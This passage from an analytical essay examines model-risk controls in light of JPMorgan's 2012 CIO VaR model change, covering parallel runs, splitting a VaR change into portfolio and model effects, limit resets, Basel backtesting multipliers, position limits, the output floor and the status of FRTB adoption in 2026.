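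The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. The OCC's notice to national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models, which was the OCC's complaint against JPMorgan.

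The new guidance keeps validation, independent challenge and backtesting, but it is looser on several points that matter in this case. It allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and decide on controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. SR 11-7 had a similar exception, but its main example was a shortage of data. A unit that has exceeded its risk limit could easily describe its need for a new model as urgent.

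SR 11-7 warned that spreadsheets are particularly prone to model risk. The new guidance mentions spreadsheets only when it excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model. A VaR model that runs on spreadsheets would still count, but a bank might be tempted to treat one of its formulas, such as a division by a sum, as simple arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI models, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on those.

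### Running both models side by side

SR 11-7 recommends testing both the old and new models' forecasts against actual results. If the new model does no better, its developers should expect to make more changes before it replaces the old one. The 2026 guidance drops this advice, although it still suggests comparing a model with others.

JPMorgan's reviewers made no such comparison before approving the new model. The test is less reliable when the error is modest. Over a year of 250 trading days, a sound 95% VaR should have 12 or 13 exceptions, and one that is 20% too low should have 23 or 24. A bank that rejects any model with 18 or more exceptions will reject the sound model about one time in ten and accept the flawed one about as often.

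Running both models can also reveal a problem before losses do. The old model's VaR was twice the new model's in late January and 2.8 times the new model's by 6 April. That growing gap was a reason to investigate what the traders were buying and how the new model treated it, even if every day's result had been within both forecasts. The gap also didn't depend on the traders' valuations, which were too favourable.

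A parallel run fails if nobody has to explain why the old and new models give different results. The bank also has to decide in advance which model's figure it will measure against the limit while both are running, or traders will prefer the lower one.

### Splitting a change in VaR

If a bank keeps the old model running, it can work out how much of a change in reported VaR came from the model and how much from the portfolio. Let P₀ be the portfolio on the first date and P₁ the portfolio on the second, each with the market data for its date. The change in reported VaR is then

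V_new(P₁) − V_old(P₀) = [V_old(P₁) − V_old(P₀)] + [V_new(P₁) − V_old(P₁)]

The first bracket is the change that the bank would have reported if it had kept the old model. The second is the effect of changing the model. For the CIO between 9 January and 6 April 2012, in millions of dollars,

68 − 88 = (192 − 88) + (68 − 192)

−20 = 104 − 124

The CIO's risk, as measured by the old model, had more than doubled, but a manager who saw only the reported figures would have concluded that the CIO had reduced its risk by almost a quarter.

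A risk report should show separately how much the portfolio and the model each changed VaR, because the two changes call for different decisions. When the portfolio adds $104 million to VaR, the traders' managers have to decide whether they want that much risk. When a model change removes $124 million, the reviewers have to explain why. If the report shows only the total, the reduction from the model can hide the increase from the portfolio.

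The bank should also keep reporting the model change's effect separately after the day of the switch. The change lowered the CIO's VaR by about $66 million on 27 January and by almost twice as much on 6 April, so a footnote giving only the first day's effect would have understated the later one.

The split depends on the order of calculation. The bank could instead measure the model's effect on the January portfolio first, then use the new model to measure the portfolio's growth. If the new model would have halved VaR on 9 January, as it did later that month, it would have given a VaR of $44 million. The model's effect would then be −$44 million and the portfolio's +$24 million. The total is still −$20 million, but the growth in risk looks much smaller because it is measured with the model in dispute. Measuring growth with the old model is more useful while managers are still deciding whether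 to trust the new one.

The $104 million also includes any effect of new market data, since the 264-day sample changed between January and April. The bank can separate this effect from the effect of trading by running the old model on January's positions with April's data. Trading was probably the main cause, because the portfolio tripled.

### Resetting the limit

To keep the permitted risk the same, JPMorgan would have had to halve the CIO's limit from $95 million to $47.5 million. The CIO's VaR of $66 million on the first day of the new model would then have been 39% over the limit, the same percentage by which the old model's $132 million exceeded the old limit. Adopting the model would not have ended the breach, so the CIO would have had much less reason to hurry the reviewers.

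JPMorgan had no rule that required it to reset the VaR limit when the model changed. Resetting the limit would have been the easiest control and probably the most effective, because it works even if nobody finds the mistake in the model.

A limit that is reset only once can become outdated if the new model lowers measured risk more for later trades than for earlier ones. On 6 April the CIO's VaR under the new model would have exceeded a limit of $47.5 million by 43%, while its VaR under the old model exceeded the original limit by 102%. The new limit would have had to be about $34 million to show the same percentage excess that day. It is safer to apply both limits, each to its own model, for about the first six months and to count exceeding either one as a breach.

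### Approval and scrutiny from outside

A regulator can require a bank to get permission before changing a model. In January 2012, US regulators required approval for models used to calculate capital, but JPMorgan did not submit its new VaR model to the OCC because the bank planned to use the model only for its own limits and public reports. According to Levin's letter, the OCC later decided that the model had needed approval because it had nonstandard features and understated risk. The OCC also made the bank recalculate and increase its risk-weighted assets.

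The Senate investigators' report of March 2013 recommended that regulators require banks to disclose any new model that substantially lowers measured risk or capital, and that regulators investigate the reduction. JPMorgan's model clearly fit this description. The OCC already had the forecast that VaR would fall sharply, but it was not required to act on it.

In his letter, Levin went further and asked regulators to bar nonstandard techniques in a model until the bank proves that they are at least as accurate and reliable as those they replace. The existing rules required examiners to ask questions about an unusual technique, but Levin wanted the bank to have to justify it. His example was West End, the unapproved pricing tools in the CIO's model. This rule is sensible when a bank already has a working model, but it is hard to apply to a new product that no earlier model covers.

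He also asked regulators to consider requiring banks to use the same VaR models for capital, limits and public reports. That would have required the CIO's new model to go to the OCC for approval. It would also mean that any model that reduced required capital automatically loosened the trading limits. A separate internal model can be less biased, because a higher figure doesn't increase the capital the bank must hold, but only if somebody checks changes to it as carefully as changes to the capital model.

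Under the European Commission's rules for VaR-based capital models, a European Union bank needs approval for a change that moves its total model-based requirement for market risk by 5% or more, or any single component, such as VaR, by 10% or more. The bank measures the effect over up to 15 business days, so it has to run both versions of the model during that time. US rules require notice of changes that materially affect risk-weighted assets, but they don't set a percentage threshold.

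A 50% cut in VaR is five times the EU's 10% threshold, so a regulator would have spotted it easily. But the EU rules apply to capital models, and a bank could argue that they don't cover a model it uses only for internal limits. A bank could also stay below the threshold by splitting the change, since seven successive cuts of 9.5% would halve VaR. The EU forbids this, but a supervisor may find it hard to prove that seven changes over three years were really one.

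Public disclosure lets investors ask questions that a regulator missed, and it can discourage a bank from adopting a model it would be embarrassed to explain. But disclosure is slow. JPMorgan first published a VaR from the new model on 13 April, three weeks after Drew had ordered the traders to stop. Even a full explanation that day would have come too late to keep the portfolio from growing. A regulator who received a monthly breakdown of how much of the change in VaR came from the model and how much from the portfolio could have acted in February.

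### Backtesting with penalties

The Basel Committee's scale raises the capital multiplier on a bank's 99% VaR as exceptions accumulate over 250 days. The last column of the table shows the multiplier needed to correct a VaR that produces the number of exceptions in each row, assuming normally distributed losses.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Basel multiplier | Multiplier needed to correct the VaR |
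|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 3.99 (for 10) |

The last column is calculated from the bank's exception rate. For example, five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. A normally distributed loss exceeds 2.05 standard deviations 2% of the time and 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the bank's VaR is too low by a factor of 2.33/2.05. Multiplying 3 by that factor gives 3.40. The scale is therefore close to a fair correction and adds little penalty.

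A regulator normally takes no action when a model is in the green zone. A model in the yellow zone may be accurate but unlucky, since an accurate model lands there by chance in about one year in nine. The regulator presumes that a model in the red zone is wrong, because an accurate model should have ten exceptions in only about one year in 4,000.

The multiplier stops at 4, which is too low to offset the error in a very bad model. A bank that halves a correct VaR would expect about 31 exceptions a year and would need a multiplier of 6 to make up for the error. With a multiplier of 4, it holds only two-thirds of the capital it should, though its regulator can make it repair the model.

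JPMorgan had to backtest the VaR it used for capital, but the VaR in its 10-Q carried no penalty. Suppose it had, and that the old model was right. The new model lowered the whole bank's VaR by an estimated 32%. A 99% VaR that is 32% too low has an exception on 5.7% of days, so the fifth exception would be expected after about 88 trading days. The bank dropped the model after about 70. Backtesting the CIO's portfolio separately would have been quicker, but most exceptions would still have come after the traders had built their positions.

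Exceptions have recently risen again. Walker (2026) reported in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* that Goldman Sachs had the worst record among large US banks in the first quarter of 2026, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also lost more than their models had forecast. Buttle (2026) reported in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the volatile third quarter, and that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher capital multipliers.

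When several banks have exceptions in the same turbulent quarter, the most likely explanation is that their models were slow to adjust, as in 2007–2009, rather than that the banks manipulated them. A cluster of exceptions at one bank in a calm quarter would be much more suspicious. The penalty is the same in both cases, which is a weakness if the aim is to catch manipulation, but it does compensate for a VaR that is too low.

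### Limits that don't depend on the model

A bank can limit the size of its positions directly, and a new VaR model has no effect on such a limit. Suppose an index trades $10 billion a day and a bank thinks it could sell a fifth of that, or $2 billion a day, without moving the price much. If it wants to be able to close any position in ten days, it should hold no more than $20 billion of the index.

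Such a limit, which the SCP lacked, would have made the model's mistakes matter less, though it would not have revealed them. But the bank's own trades count towards the market's volume, so its buying can raise the limit. If the CIO's buying raised daily trading from $10 billion to $12 billion, the limit would rise from $20 billion to $24 billion just as the position was becoming harder to sell. The bank should therefore exclude its own trades or use the volume from before it began buying.

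Managers also have to enforce limits on positions. JPMorgan had a limit on CS01, which did not depend on the VaR model, and the portfolio exceeded it for 71 trading days in a row, according to Levin's letter. When staff told Drew in February that the CIO was $18.6 million over this limit, she answered, "I have no memory of this limit", and called it outdated. The measures detected the breaches, but the breaches had no consequences, and their number across all the CIO's limits and advisory levels rose from six in the last quarter of 2011 to 170 in the next quarter and 160 in April alone.

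Regulators have a similar tool in the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (RWA) with its own models, and again with standard formulas that are the same for every bank. Under the Basel rules, the total it uses for capital can't be lower than 72.5% of the total from the standard formulas. Suppose a bank has RWA of $80 billion on its own models and $100 billion on the standard formulas. If a model change halves its own figure to $40 billion, it still has to use $72.5 billion. Its RWA for capital purposes falls by $7.5 billion instead of $40 billion.

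The floor did not exist in this form in 2012. Because it applies to the entire bank, it would have reduced the reward for the capital savings in Martin-Artajo's December plan only if JPMorgan's total had been close to the minimum. One unit can still lower its own figure if other units are well above the minimum. The floor also does not affect internal VaR limits, so it would not have prevented the model change that ended the CIO's breach.

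### The reform of the trading-book rules

The Basel Committee rewrote its capital rules for trading in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The new rules replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. The two measures are almost equal if losses follow a normal distribution, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR.

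This part of the reform would not have helped at JPMorgan, whose 10-Q VaR was already an average of the worst days.

Approval by trading desk would have been more useful. Regulators could previously approve a model that worked well for the bank as a whole even if it failed for one portfolio. The reform requires each desk to qualify separately, and a desk that fails must use the standard formulas. A desk loses approval if it has more than 12 exceptions to a 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to a 97.5% VaR. A desk whose 99% VaR is half the correct size should have its thirteenth exception after about 106 trading days, which again would have been too late in 2012.

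The profit-and-loss attribution test can work faster. Each day, the bank uses the risk model to calculate how much the desk's positions should have gained or lost, then compares the result with the change in value calculated by the desk's main pricing systems. Over 250 days, the two series have to rise and fall together, and gains and losses of each size have to be about equally common in both. If they don't match, the model is missing something that affects the desk's profits.

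The Basel standard uses a rank correlation to measure whether the series move together, and a clear pass requires a correlation of at least 0.80. It compares their sizes using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of days on which each series is below a given amount. A clear pass requires a statistic of no more than 0.09, and a desk fails outright if it is above 0.12.

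Suppose a model halves every gain and loss, as JPMorgan's division error could have done. The rank correlation between the modeled and true results would be 1, because halving the numbers doesn't change their order. But if results are normally distributed, the gap between the two distributions is largest at 0.68 standard deviations above the mean. The true result is below that level on 75% of days and the halved one on 91%. The desk would fail because this difference of 0.16 exceeds the limit of 0.12.

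The test would have caught the error only if JPMorgan had passed each day's actual market moves through the faulty formula. If staff had entered the moves directly into the pricing tools, they would have skipped the formula's division step, and the model would have passed. The test also does little to detect biased valuations, because it relies on the bank's own prices.

The reform also requires banks to use the standard formulas for tranches instead of their own models. For other positions, it assumes longer selling periods than the old ten days, such as 40 days for changes in the spreads of investment-grade companies and 60 for high-yield ones. These periods depend on the type of contract, not the size of the position, so they would have been too short for a portfolio that might have taken five months to sell.

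The United States had not finished adopting the reform by early December 2026. After a backlash against a 2023 version, the agencies issued a new proposal in March 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). It covers the largest banks and others with significant trading activity, and lets other banks opt in (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). It would replace VaR with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that it set no deadline, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*,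 2026).

The US version is milder than the Basel standard and leaves out the output floor, which puts pressure on Europe, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is now considering changes to it. Making its temporary relief permanent would cut requirements most, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). In 2025 the European Commission postponed the new trading rules to 1 January 2027. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that it has since planned permanent changes to them to keep European banks competitive with American ones.

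The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date for most of its version. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the part on internal models by a year, to 2028. Fourteen years after JPMorgan's losses, the three jurisdictions therefore still relied largely on VaR to set capital for trading.

### Whether suspicion keeps risk figures too high

Banks can object that special scrutiny of models that lower risk figures can hold back good ones. If a VaR is 25% too high, traders under a fixed limit can hold only four-fifths of the positions managers intended. Developers may stop working on improvements if every reduction leads to an investigation. JPMorgan's third model, which cut its average VaR by 24% in late 2012, may well have been an improvement, and a rule that blocked large reductions would have stopped it.

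An exaggerated risk figure can also make a bank less safe. SR 11-7 warns that users may begin to discount a model that is too conservative. The CIO's staff did something like this when they dismissed the CRM and the CS01 limit. ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade body, raises a related complaint about capital rules. It welcomed the new US proposal but argued that parts of it still don't match economic risk well enough. It had already found that the US version reduced the reform's effect on capital under internal models by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). ISDA's members benefit from lower requirements, so its view of the right level deserves some caution, but standard formulas do treat many hedges crudely.

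The objection is a strong argument against blocking model changes that lower VaR, but a much weaker one against checking them. SR 11-7 notes that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Traders therefore already look for errors that make VaR too high, without any special rule, but someone else has to look for errors that make it too low. According to Levin's letter, Martin-Artajo asked Hagan for new models in the early summer of 2011 in order to get lower figures. He may have believed that the old figures were too high, but reviewers who knew about the request would have had good reason to ask for more evidence.

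The EU's approach addresses part of the objection, because its thresholds apply to increases as well as reductions. Resetting the limit addresses more of it, because traders gain nothing from the model change itself if a lower VaR brings a lower limit. Reviewers can then judge the model mainly on its accuracy, and managers can raise the limit if the evidence shows that the old model was too cautious.

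The remaining drawback is delay, which would have cost the SCP little. The portfolio had earned about $2 billion in five years, or $100 million a quarter. If a sound new model had lowered its VaR by 20% and so allowed positions a quarter larger, waiting three months for a parallel run would have cost about $25 million in lost profit. Even a 1% chance of preventing half of the eventual $6.2 billion loss would have been worth about $31 million. Most portfolios can't lose nearly that much, so a shorter test makes sense for them.
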